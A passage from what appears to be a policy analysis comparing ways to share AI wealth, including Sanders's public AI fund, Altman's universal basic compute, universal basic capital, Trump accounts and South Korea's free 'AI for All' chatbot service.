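The conflict-of-interest rules do not, however, cover the people the commission would put on company boards or the party leaders who would write the lists, even though AI companies can spend heavily on elections. Sanders complained in June that this spending was already making talks with executives harder. The commission would also have to report every year on what commissioners did as company directors, but another clause bars commissioners from being directors, so read literally, the report would cover nobody. This looks like a drafting mistake, but it concerns company boards, where the fund would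 have much of its influence and where decisions are usually made in private.

When Sanders published the bill, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so one party could have controlled every step of the appointments. *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. If the commission existed next year, Democratic leaders would write the lists and a Republican president would choose from them. One party would then find it harder to capture the commission, although the two sides might also leave seats empty for months.

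### The plans after the November elections

Neither plan is close to becoming law. If the current Congress doesn't pass Sanders's bill before the new one meets in January, the bill will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democratic majorities would improve its chances, but President Trump could veto it.

In June, Trump spoke of giving Americans "pieces" of AI companies and making the public a partner. In an October interview with TIME, he ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers but said "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As of July, Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the administration.

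The OpenAI offer is no further along. Axios described the July talks as very preliminary and said a deal with the AI developers would probably need an act of Congress. The day after the elections, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a policy agenda for the 2028 presidential race. Jolyen's summary of the agenda includes employee ownership and profit-sharing but no public wealth fund.

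The idea has also drawn interest in Malaysia. Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November that he agreed in principle with Sanders and had told two ministries to study a national AI fund, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. His government has not explained how it would pay for the fund or who would benefit. The fund would also lack the power Sanders wants, because Malaysia cannot order American companies to issue it shares.

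### A regulator that owns shares

Sanders thinks the public needs votes because outside regulation is too weak. A director can object to a dangerous product while it is still a plan, but a regulator may not learn about it until the company has built it. In the Roll Call report, Sanders says the aim is to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

DeHaven replies that a government that owns shares in AI companies can no longer be neutral towards them. It buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them, and its decisions in each role would affect the value of its own investment. A fund that paid dividends would give voters the same conflict of interest. If Congress were considering a safety rule that would lower the value of Sanders's fund by 10 per cent, the yearly payout would stand to fall by $35 billion, or about $100 for every American. An AI company could then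 campaign against the rule as a cut in everyone's dividend.

Some of Sanders's other plans would run into the same difficulty. According to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, he intends to reintroduce a bill next year that would suspend the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Passing it would probably make AI shares fall sharply. Voters might accept this if they were frightened enough, but they would be easier to persuade before they had a dividend to lose.

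Trump said in June that people are "gonna like it better" if they share in the companies' success, Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026) reported. The effect on public opinion may be why some executives support the idea. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* is sympathetic to the bill but objects to this effect, warning that taxpayers would come to depend on companies that replace workers and use enormous amounts of electricity.

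Competition is a harder problem, because the fund would own half of every large competitor. If one AI company cut its prices and took customers from another, the fund would gain on one holding and lose on the other. It would earn more if both kept their prices high. Ordinary index funds also own shares in competitors, but none has half the votes in a whole industry. American Action Forum overstates the law when it calls such common ownership generally illegal, because the law it cites stops the same person from serving on the boards of two competing firms, not from owning shares in both.

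The bill would forbid the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competitors. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the fund's directors have the same official goals. The doubt seems justified. If directors at five companies all voted against a price cut because it threatened solvency, a court would struggle to tell whether they had coordinated. The antitrust officials who might bring the case would also work for the government that owned the shares.

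### The Intel stake

The US government already has some experience owning part of a technology company. In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government would take about 10 per cent of the company. He said he had suggested the stake to Tan and that Tan had agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

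The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of Intel's ordinary shares. The money came from grants that Congress had funded to support American chipmaking. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The formal terms are close to those of the non-voting stake in the invented company.

By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent since the deal, which would make the government's stake worth about $44 billion. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that Trump put the gain at $60 billion in October. Axios notes that other chip shares rose too, so the increase doesn't show whether the government helped Intel. Citizens have no claim to any of the profit, because the administration has never set up a formal fund to hold such stakes or distribute the returns.

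Intel is a weak precedent for Sanders's plan in one respect, since the government took a small stake and almost no formal control, but it is more useful as a warning about how the government acquires stakes. The president pressed for the stake just after demanding that the chief executive resign, so Intel may not have agreed entirely freely. By the Cato Institute's count, the government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, including Intel, and DeHaven says it did so without congressional approval. Earlier administrations also bought shares in companies, most famously in banks during the 2008 financial crisis, but Congress had authorised the bank purchases.

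Sanders's bill would be an improvement here because every company above the threshold would give up the same share, so no president could decide which firms had to contribute or offer one of them a better deal. The tax would follow a fixed rule, although the commission would have wide discretion over how to use the votes afterwards. Altman's version, in which all leading developers contribute equally, has some of the same advantage. A stake in OpenAI alone would lack this advantage, and a competitor could reasonably suspect that OpenAI had received special treatment in return.

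### Nvidia and a rescue without a stake

In November 2026 Trump stepped in to restore Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the most widely used AI chips, after a scandal led to Huang's removal. The president pressed the company's board and strongly implied that Huang would be safe from prosecution over possible breaches of export controls, according to *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) from the progressive news site Common Dreams. Nvidia's market value rose by nearly a trillion dollars the following Monday.

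The government had not announced a stake in Nvidia at the time, although Trump had considered one. In a television interview that day, Trump said he would have "loved" to buy shares but worried that this could expose the government to charges of insider trading. An official who knows about an export decision before it becomes public could make the government a lot of money, or appear to have done so.

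Nvidia made up about 8 per cent of the S&P 500 share index in October, so tens of millions of Americans owned some of its stock through their pensions. The economist Justin Wolfers estimated that the stock's first fall in November cost the average household nearly $2,000. A president therefore had a strong reason to rescue the company even without a public fund.

The episode weakens the claim that public shares would create a new conflict of interest. The government already protects a favoured AI company when enough voters and investors depend on it. Sanders's fund would probably increase the pressure to do so, since people without savings would also depend on AI shares. The bill would forbid using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still vote money from elsewhere, and nothing in the bill would stop a president from calling a company's board.

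Common Dreams reports that Trump's Nvidia shares gained up to $15 million in value that Monday. The bill would ban the commissioners from owning AI shares, but not the president who nominates them.

### Separating the income from the votes

Sanders would give one commission both the income from AI companies and half the votes in them. Other designs separate the income from the votes. Abdul El-Sayed, whom Michigan elected to the Senate in November, campaigned on a plan in which public-interest directors would hold a majority on AI company boards. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026) would also require every leading AI developer to adopt a charter binding it to weigh the public interest against profit. Its examples include the American commissions that can veto major decisions by power and water companies.

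Public directors of this kind could stop a dangerous product, and the government would not get richer when the company sold more. Citizens would get no dividend, so they would not lose payments if the directors slowed the company down. Choosing the directors would be as serious a problem as in Sanders's bill, because a president or party that picked most of them could run the company.

A government that wanted only the income could take non-voting shares, or tax the companies and build public AI models with the money, as Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier prefer. It could also put its shares in a fund that gradually sold them and bought a broad mix of others. Such a fund would still benefit if AI made the whole economy richer, but it would lose little if one AI company failed or a new competitor overtook it. The diversified fund in OpenAI's April paper is closer to this than Senator Sanders's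 bill is. The senator could not accept such a fund without giving up his main aim, because the government would lose voting power as the fund sold its shares.

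## Compute or company shares held by each citizen

Whoever runs a state fund also casts the votes that come with its shares. Some proposals would avoid this by giving every citizen their own holding. Universal basic compute would give each person a share of AI computing capacity, while universal basic capital would give them company shares or other assets that earn an income. An allocating body would still have to distribute these holdings, but it might have less power afterwards over people who could use, keep or sell them.

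### Sam Altman's slice of compute

Altman first supported basic income and backed a trial that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot. In May 2024, shortly before the results came out, he raised an alternative on the All-In podcast. Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman* records him wondering whether everyone might get a slice of the compute behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research, and would own "part of the productivity" instead of receiving dollars.

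He was more tentative in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He said he was open to strange-sounding ideas such as a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but thought that making AI as cheap as possible might have the same effect.

Altman gave his most detailed version in This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), an interview with the comedian Theo Von. He asked Von to imagine that the world's AI systems produce 20 quintillion tokens a year, a token being roughly a word of AI output. Companies would sell 12 quintillion in the usual way. The other 8 quintillion would go equally to the world's 8 billion people, who could sell their tokens or pool them for a joint project. Altman called this a crazy idea and "maybe a bad one".

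He told Von that everyone would get a trillion tokens, but the correct figure is a billion:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{18}\text{ tokens}}{8 \times 10^{9}\text{ people}} = 10^{9}\text{ tokens per person}$$

The slip makes a big difference to what people could do with their share. A billion tokens a year is about 83 million a month. The heaviest user inside OpenAI uses about 100 billion a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), or 1,200 times as much. A trillion a year would have put every person on Earth close to that level, but it would require a thousand times as many tokens.

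By 2026 Altman had lost some of his faith in basic income. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him calling for "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

Altman has not said who would issue the slices. OpenAI could issue its own, a government could buy capacity and distribute it, or an international body could collect tokens from every AI company. He has described a slice both as a share of one model's compute and as a share of the world's AI output. He also has not explained who would have to honour a slice if the company behind it failed, or if that company's government barred it from serving people in another country.

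These gaps matter because OpenAI, Altman's company, would probably be one of the suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that he expects AI companies to sell intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity. If a government paid for everyone's slice of compute, OpenAI would gain a very large customer that could not easily leave. Weeks fears that compute credits from private companies would replace citizenship with dependence on a company, and argues that real redistribution needs public laws and progressive taxes.

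### One person's monthly allotment

Suppose a café owner receives 83.3 million tokens a month, the amount in Altman's example after correcting the arithmetic. The tokens work on one company's model, which charges other customers $3 per million, so the allotment is worth $250 a month. All prices in this example are invented. The café owner uses 30 million tokens, which would otherwise cost $90, to run an AI agent that keeps the accounts and orders stock, and sells the other 53.3 million for $160.

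The issuer can change the value of this allotment in several ways without taking away any tokens. The table compares the allotment with a $250 cash payment.

| What the issuer does | Value of the allotment | Tokens that $250 in cash would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $250 | 83.3 million |
| Halves its price to $1.50 | $125 | 166.7 million |
| Doubles its price to $6 | $500 | 41.7 million |
| Retires the model and swaps four old tokens for one on a new model costing $6 | $125 | 41.7 million |
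| Bans business use of allotments | $50 | 83.3 million |
| Bans resale | $90 | 83.3 million |

A ban on business use would stop the café owner from using the tokens for bookkeeping. It would also deter most buyers, and the $50 figure holds only if tokens restricted to private use still sell for 60 cents per million. A ban on resale would allow the bookkeeping but leave the café owner with 53.3 million tokens that nobody could use. Under either ban, someone who had cash instead could spend it with a competitor.

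The allotment does better than cash when token prices rise, because 83.3 million tokens still cover the same work. This protection depends on setting the allotment in tokens. If the issuer promised $250 of credit instead, a doubling of the price would halve what the café owner could do with it. Even a fixed number of tokens could cover less work if a new version of the model wrote longer chains of reasoning before each answer and used twice as many tokens on the same accounts.

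If the recent past is a guide, prices are more likely to fall. In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, the $250 allotment would be worth $25 after a year and $2.50 after two. It could still do the café's accounts, but it would no longer provide much income.

A fixed fraction of the world's computing capacity should hold its value better than a fixed number of tokens, because its owner would get more tokens as the machines improved. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give some theoretical support for this in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, which models an economy where AI can do all essential work. In their model, AI software becomes so abundant that its share of income falls towards zero, while nearly all income goes to the owners of scarce physical capital, such as chips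 and robots. If they are right, people should want a claim on the machines themselves.

### Selling a slice

The café owner can sell the whole allotment and buy from another company if the issuer's model is poor at bookkeeping or its terms forbid something the café needs. This right to sell reduces the issuer's power, because a person it refuses to serve only has to find a buyer for the allotment.

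A right to resell compute tokens works only if the issuer has to accept them from whoever holds them. Tokens for a hosted model would normally sit in an account that the issuer runs, so the issuer could punish a critic by freezing the account before the critic sold any tokens. The right would therefore need some legal protection, and probably a register of holdings that the issuer did not control.

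Resale could also defeat the purpose of the scheme. Most people would have little use for 83 million tokens a month, while companies running thousands of AI agents would want as many as they could get. If nine people in ten sold everything, buyers would acquire 7.2 of the 8 quintillion tokens. Added to the 12 quintillion already on the market, that would put 96 per cent of the world's supply in buyers' hands. The sellers would have been paid, so they would be no worse off than under a cash scheme, but they would no longer have the productive capacity that was supposed to make compute better than cash.

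It would help to let people sell each month's tokens but not the right to future ones. Someone who regretted selling in May could then keep June's tokens. Without that limit, a person in debt might sign away a lifetime of compute for a few thousand dollars. Russia had a similar problem in the early 1990s, when it gave citizens tradable vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people soon sold their vouchers for very little, and insiders and investors built up large holdings.

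### Productive capacity or the money to buy it

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Sam Manning, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue for distributing the means of production early in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. They compare two futures. In one, people live on a basic income and hope that nobody reduces it. In the other, people have AI tools and the skills to use them before advanced AI arrives, and some run businesses for a few hours a week while AI agents do most of the work. They argue that people would be participants in the second future rather than dependents, as in the first.

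One proposal is to treat compute as a public utility, with a basic allocation for every citizen and organisation. Compute alone would not be enough in much of the world, so the proposal would also fund electricity, internet connections, affordable devices and training. A farmer without reliable power can't do much with a billion tokens, but could at least sell them if there were a resale market.

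Trammell and Ho make the opposing case with an older argument about food stamps, which is that if people can buy what they need, the state can give them cash and let them choose. People who receive a basic income can use it to buy productive capital, such as company shares or a family farm, or they can spend it on other things. The same reasoning applies to compute, since the café owner with $250 in cash can buy the same tokens or fix the coffee machine instead.

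Trammell and Ho, writing about ownership of capital, give three main reasons to provide something in kind anyway. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Concentrated ownership may also be dangerous for everyone, so each person who keeps some capital helps to protect the others. Finally, the state may be able to provide some things more cheaply than individuals could buy them.

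The first two reasons favor shares over compute, because nobody can build up savings from tokens that expire every month. The case for compute is stronger in a shortage. Briefly's *Sam Altman says AI will eventually be sold like electricity and water* reports Altman's warning that if OpenAI builds too little capacity, high prices could push AI access towards the wealthy or force governments to ration it. Cash would then offer poor protection, because everyone would be bidding for the same few chips. A guaranteed quantity of compute would be worth much more, if somebody could make the issuer deliver it.

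It is less clear that compute turns dependents into participants. A person who runs a business on a monthly allotment depends on whoever issues it, and may lose both the business and the benefit if the allotment stops. Huang and Manning's argument seems to depend more on timing than on the choice between compute and cash. They want to spread assets while ordinary people still have bargaining power, and they accept that a basic income could serve the same purpose if it came early enough.

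Their main historical example is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. Local officials and banks kept many Black veterans from using it, which shows the risk of giving administrators discretion over who benefits. A veteran who had finished a degree no longer needed the agency that paid for it. Brazilian families who got cisterns became less dependent on politicians for much the same reason. A monthly allocation of compute is more like regular deliveries from a water truck, because recipients continue to depend on the provider.

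### Ranking schemes by control over capital

Company shares last longer than tokens and can carry votes. Trammell and Ho rank proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. Philanthropy ranks lowest because the owners of capital can stop giving. A basic income ranks slightly higher because citizens can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. A state fund ranks above that, since it can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends from a company that has moved abroad.

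Universal basic capital ranks higher still. Citizens hold the shares themselves, so they can vote and receive dividends without going through the state. The highest-ranked scheme, which Trammell and Ho admit sounds cartoonish, gives each citizen some valuable equipment with a kill switch that can shut it down or even destroy it. The switch is meant to replace the strike, because people whose labour nobody needs can't stop a factory by staying at home.

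Terrorists and blackmailers could obviously exploit kill switches on power stations or data centres, and the proposal is mainly useful for showing what full control would involve. Universal basic compute isn't in the ranking, but it might give citizens a mild version of the same power. If they held 40 per cent of the world's capacity, as in Altman's example, a large group could refuse to sell its tokens to a company it disliked. This would affect the company only if the issuer had to leave unused tokens idle and couldn't sell the spare capacity itself.

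Trammell and Ho point out that the ranking is not clear-cut. A democratic state that used its votes forcefully might give citizens more say over companies than a hundred million small shareholders who never vote. The state can negotiate with a board as one large shareholder, while scattered shareholders first have to find each other. Individual ownership makes it harder for a president to seize control of everyone's votes at once, but it may leave more power with founders and managers.

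The economists Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favour broad share ownership for a different reason, as insurance. Nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how many jobs it will replace. If progress stalls, AI shares will earn modest returns and people will still have their wages. If AI replaces most workers, wages will fall, and so will revenue from the wage taxes that fund most governments' welfare spending, but AI shares should earn their highest returns.

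Giving each citizen compute or company shares has been called predistribution, because it spreads ownership before the profits arrive instead of taxing them afterwards. Ordinary taxes on the returns to capital can discourage people from investing. Korinek and Lockwood think public or widely held shares could avoid this, but that would depend on how people got the shares. Investors who expected the government to take more of their companies' shares every few years would invest less, much as they would under a tax.

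The insurance would also have to be large. At a payout of 5 per cent a year, replacing a $50,000 wage takes $1 million of shares. The $7 trillion fund that Bernie Sanders has proposed would come to only about $20,600 per American if the government split it into individual holdings.

### Shares that nobody can sell

Growiec and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ownership, with a condition that many supporters of universal basic capital might dislike. Their measure of inequality is the variance of people's productive resources, in logarithms and relative to the average. Once AI software earns almost nothing, it comes to

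$$V = s_K^2 V_K + s_H^2 V_H + 2 s_K s_H C$$

Here $V_K$ is the inequality in capital, $V_H$ is the inequality in people's capacity for mental work, and $s_K$ and $s_H$ are the shares of national income that go to each. The covariance $C$ is high if the same people have a lot of both. If capital earns 40 per cent of income, inequality in capital has a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If AI does all the work, all income goes to the owners of capital, so $s_K$ rises to 1 and $s_H$ falls to 0. Inequality in capital then has a weight of 1 and alone determines inequality in income.

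Growiec and colleagues conclude that individual holdings "should not be transferable or accumulable", because otherwise the holdings would stop reducing inequality. They assert this without deriving it from their model, which takes the distribution of ownership as given and does not include decisions about whether to sell.

Suppose ten people each receive $10,000 of shares that pay $500 a year, and eight of them sell to the ninth. The ninth now gets $4,500 a year, the tenth gets $500 and the eight sellers get nothing. The sellers are no poorer at first, because each has $10,000 in cash, but inequality returns as they spend it. If they put the money into other investments or a useful degree, inequality might not return, so this argument for restricting sales does not require a complete ban.

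A ban on selling shares would also take away much of what makes ownership valuable. People could not use their shares to pay for an operation or start a business. They would be stuck with whoever managed the shares, even if the government appointed managers who used the votes to help its friends. The ban would have to cover loans too, or people would borrow against their future dividends and hand the income to a lender. Trammell and Ho mention a similar limit for basic income, modelled on the American law that stops people from borrowing against social security.

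A share without votes or the right to sell gives its holder little more than a dividend. Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on capital could produce much the same incomes if it funded a basic income that grew with the returns to capital. But they expect real ownership to be more secure, because under the tax a small group would still own the capital and could move it abroad, hide its value or lobby for the payments to grow more slowly.

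A compromise would let people move their holdings but not cash them in. The economist John Roemer designed a similar system in the 1990s, with coupons that citizens could exchange for shares in mutual funds but could not sell for money. Citizens could switch out of a fund they distrusted, and billionaires could not buy up the coupons. People in urgent need of cash would still be unable to sell their holdings, but a separate basic income could help them.

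### Trump accounts

The United States has a small scheme of individual holdings, created by a law that President Trump signed in July 2025. It gives children investment accounts, known as Trump accounts, which families could pay into from July 2026. The Treasury adds $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 to 2028, and Los Angeles Times' *Trump Accounts* (2026) notes that this period covers Trump's current term. Each account is legally a retirement account, and the money generally stays in it until the year the child turns 18, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Accounts Draw $1B From Families and Friends* (2026).

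In October the Treasury automatically opened accounts for eligible children, which brought the total to nearly 70 million. But an adult still has to ask for the $1,000. Hindustan Times' *Millions of Parents Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* reports that only 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those who qualified, had received it by early December. Private gifts don't need a parent's consent, and Michael and Susan Dell's donations of $250 had reached 1.2 million children before the automatic enrolment and nearly 25 million soon after. Parents had left more than 90 per cent of those accounts unclaimed, so many families may not know the money exists.

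The programme puts its total at more than $9 billion, including money that donors have promised but not yet given. That is about $130 per account. The gap between accounts is large, because families and friends can add up to $5,000 a year for each child. At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, a child with only the government's $1,000 would have about $2,400 after 18 years. A child whose family also paid in the full $5,000 every year would have about $143,000. The scheme could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor children, even though everyone under 18 can have an account.

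The accounts also give families little control over companies. The original rules limited investments to broad index funds, whose managers normally vote the shares. In September the Treasury began to allow wealthy donors to give shares in single companies, which lets the donors avoid capital gains tax. Many children are due to get one SpaceX share from the company and one from Elon Musk, together worth about $280. According to Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions*, an Anthropic co-founder, reportedly Tom Brown, also plans a large gift. The investor Brad Gerstner told the outlet that he wants everybody to own shares in Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI.

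If that happened, tens of millions of families would have a small reason to oppose anything that hurt those companies. Sanders's fund raised a similar worry, but here no public body would get votes in return. The sums are probably too small now to change many people's views on AI policy.

The president's name on the accounts may win some gratitude, but eligibility for the $1,000 does not depend on a family's politics. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, opened accounts for his children and told other parents not to let the name scare them, according to Hindustan Times. Donors have more discretion over who receives their money. The Dells chose children in areas below a certain income, and another couple chose children born in Montana in 2023 and 2024.

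According to El Cronista's *The government pays $1,000 for every baby born between 2025 and 2028*, the account holder takes control at 18 and can keep the money invested or withdraw it for costs such as college or a home, under the tax rules for retirement accounts. Many young adults will presumably sell, so the holdings fail the test that Growiec and colleagues set. But they have an advantage over Alaska's dividend, which politicians can cut every year, because Congress would have to pass a new law to take back the $1,000 that a child already has. It would also need a new law to give anything to babies born in 2029.

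## Free AI for every citizen in South Korea and Malta

Sam Altman's proposal to give everyone a share of AI compute is still only an idea, but two governments have schemes to give people free use of existing AI models. South Korea is preparing a chatbot service for its whole population, which three groups of Korean companies are building with state-supplied chips. Malta gives a year of ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, to people who finish a state course. Recipients can't sell their access or save it for later, so they have less protection than someone who could sell unwanted tokens. How well protected they are depends largely on who chooses the supplier and what people can use instead.

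South Korea's scheme, AI for All, has not launched yet. The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the companies were still doing final checks in early December. Until then, only people connected with the services could try them, according to SBS's *'모두의 AI' 이달 15일 출시…"유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달*.

Each group will offer a general chatbot and AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or applying for a benefit. In July, officials from the Ministry of Science and ICT, the allocating body, told bidders that the essential functions should be free and have no usage limit, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. Companies may earn money from specialised or advanced features through charges or advertising.

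OhmyNews' *전국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI'로 확정... 15일 선보인다* names the three services, and The Korea Times' *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* lists the models behind them.

| Lead company | Service | Main ways to reach it | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom (phone network) | A.dot All | Phone calls, text messages, app and web | SK Telecom's A.X K2, Upstage's Solar Open 2, Motif 3, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 |
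| Kakao (messaging) | Toktok Baksa | The KakaoTalk messenger | Kakao's Kanana, LG's EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0 |
| KT (phone network) | Ieum Cube | The Daum web portal, shopping and property sites, television | KT's Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, Upstage's Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 |

LG, Upstage and Motif each supply models to two of the three groups behind the services, so a topic that one of their models refuses to discuss might be off limits in two services.

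### The case for a Korean service

The ministry counts about 23 million users of generative AI in South Korea, or 44.5 per cent of the population. Most of them rely on free versions of foreign services, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *정부, 국민 누구나 쓰는 ‘모두의 AI’ 공모 본격 착수···연내 출시 목표*. The government wants to reduce this dependence on American and Chinese models. SK Telecom's chief executive, Jeong Jae-heon, warned in Segye Ilbo's *전화·카톡·검색으로 쓰는 국산 AI… ‘모두의 인공지능’ 개발 속도* that daily life could come to a halt if a foreign country cut off access. Jeong's company benefits from the scheme, but the risk is real for any country whose people use models run on foreign computers.

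AI for All would not end South Korea's dependence on foreign technology, because the services will run on Nvidia chips. The ministry's Kim Kyung-man answers, in *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation to Simultaneously Launch 'AI for Everyone' Service* (Han and Shin, 2026), that separate policies support Korean-made AI chips and that a popular national service would create demand for them. Even without Korean-made chips, the country would be somewhat safer than it is now. If Nvidia stopped selling to South Korea, the chips already there would keep working, whereas a foreign company could switch off a model it hosts the same day.

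The government also wants access to AI not to depend on income. Han (2026) reports in *Can AI be a public utility?* that officials describe using AI as a basic skill, like reading the Korean alphabet or doing arithmetic, and worry that unequal access will widen other social divides. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet on 1 December that the services had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign ones. If that is right, a student who can't afford a subscription would have nearly the same help as a classmate who pays for one.

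Bae did not name a test in the remarks OhmyNews quotes. The companies have sounded more cautious. A Kakao executive said in September that beating the big American companies on performance would be difficult for now, and that Kakao would focus on convenience.

However, most non-users may have reasons other than price for staying away. About a third of South Koreans have never used AI, even though basic chatbots are already free. Some might find an app confusing or see no use for one. SK Telecom's plan to let people reach an agent by ordinary phone call could help an elderly person more than another free website would.

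### Choosing three companies from six

Six companies applied to run the service: SKT, KT, Kakao, ESTsoft, MKD and Xenon (Asia Business Daily, *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao*). The ministry judged written plans and then presentations, and on 28 August it announced that SKT, Kakao and KT had won. According to Han (2026), in *SKT, Kakao, and KT Corporation Emerge as Final Winners of “AI for Everyone”*, the judges considered the quality of the models, how each applicant would use the chips, how easy the service was to use, and how it would attract users and help other Korean AI companies.

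The ministry published these criteria but not the scores. Kim Kyung-man said that the applicants had asked for the scores to be withheld, that the three winners' scores were almost identical, and that they were noticeably higher than the rest. This may all be true, but under Stokes and colleagues' test, a benefit is rule-based only if published criteria actually determine who gets what, and nobody outside the ministry can check that without the scores.

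The ranking could also affect how many chips each winner got. In July the ministry proposed that, if it chose three companies, the highest-ranked would get 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips and the others 128 each, although it said it might adjust the numbers. Under that plan, a tiny difference in unpublished scores could decide which company got twice as many chips as each of the other two.

A reasonable explanation for the result is that the winners had less than four months to launch a nationwide service, which favoured companies that already reached most of the population. Kakao's chief executive says KakaoTalk reaches 49 million people. The choice still fits Lovén's description of national AI programmes that buy mostly from a few large domestic firms, even though the three groups include dozens of smaller companies.

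Future support will depend more on usage than on judges' scores. Kim expects to know by March which services people use, and the ministry will probably give more chips to the busier ones. Another official suggested in July that the ministry might replace an operator with very few users after a yearly review. Allocating chips by usage gives officials less discretion than another round of secret scoring would, but it favors whichever company starts with the largest audience. More chips could make that company's answers faster, which would attract still more users.

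Companies outside the scheme have to compete with a free product. In *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026), the computer scientist Ko Byoung-chul warns that a government building its own public chatbots could take business from private firms. Ko would prefer the government to buy existing Korean services, so that start-ups have a record of sales to show other customers. AI for All partly meets this objection, since companies build and run the services. But it does not help a Korean start-up that hoped to charge for a general chatbot and now has three subsidised competitors.

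### How much of the AI must be Korean

At least 50 per cent of the AI in each service must come from Korean models that meet the state's standard for independent development, and at least 30 per cent must come from Korean companies other than the operator. The ministry was considering measuring these shares by the number of tokens each model generates.

Reports disagree about whether the 30 per cent quota is part of the 50 per cent quota or added to it. If it is added, a service that generates 100 million tokens a day must get at least 80 million from Korean models and can get at most 20 million from foreign ones. If it is part of the 50 per cent, the operator could use its own model for 20 million tokens, other Korean models for 30 million and foreign models for 50 million.

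박 (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* that the bidding guide set the minimum share of Korean AI at 80 per cent and gave higher scores to bidders that used more. An SK Telecom executive described the rule as "50-30-20", with no single model supplying more than half. But a ministry official told bidders in July that a company without its own model could use another firm's for the 50 per cent and would naturally meet the 30 per cent rule too. This suggests that the quotas can overlap, though the operators seem to be following the stricter version.

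The difference may matter little in practice, because the state will not pay for the use of foreign models and operators have to cover that cost themselves. Users might therefore get a weaker answer to a hard question than the operator could have given them, in return for a larger Korean AI industry. Han quotes an AI policy expert who calls AI for All "essentially an industrial policy".

Naver, the country's largest mobile platform operator, considered applying but decided not to, saying it wanted to focus on its existing AI business. The Korea Times reports that Naver was also worried about the tight timetable, the requirement to use competitors' models and a poor return on investment. Naver could stay out without losing much because it already gives its own users free AI.

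Naver also had a recent bad experience with the ministry. In January it lost its place in a separate state contest to develop a national AI model because its entry used weights from Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. ZDNet Korea's *[유미's 픽] 독파모 추가 공모 나선 정부, 기업 반응은?* reports that Naver's model was among the best in performance and ease of use, and that the ministry had not made clear at the start how independent a model had to be. Others thought Naver should have expected trouble from using Chinese weights in a project about national independence in AI.

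The quota is fixed at 50 per cent, but the definition of a Korean model leaves officials with discretion. A company cannot work out whether it meets the quota until the ministry accepts that its model counts as Korean. For AI for All, officials said that models eliminated from the state contest could still qualify. This helped keep the competition open but made it harder to predict what the standard would exclude.

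### How many people one chip can serve

All 23 million South Koreans who use generative AI could share the weights of a single model, because weights are a non-rival good. They could not share a single chip. The state supplied 512 B200 chips in 2026, and if all of those people moved to AI for All, the average load would be

$$\frac{23{,}000{,}000\text{ users}}{512\text{ chips}} \approx 45{,}000\text{ users per chip}$$

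Whether a chip could manage this depends on what people ask it to do. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, made an optimistic estimate before the launch. A B200 can write about 10,000 tokens a second when it runs Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model. Suppose each user asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each, or 2,000 tokens in all. Demand at the busiest time is six times the average, and there are 86,400 seconds in a day. One chip can then serve

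$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 86{,}400}{2{,}000 \times 6} = 72{,}000\text{ users a day}$$

On these assumptions, 512 chips would be more than enough. But Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, while SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion. Larger models generally need more computing power for each answer, and Nam warns that long conversations and agents would also add to the load.

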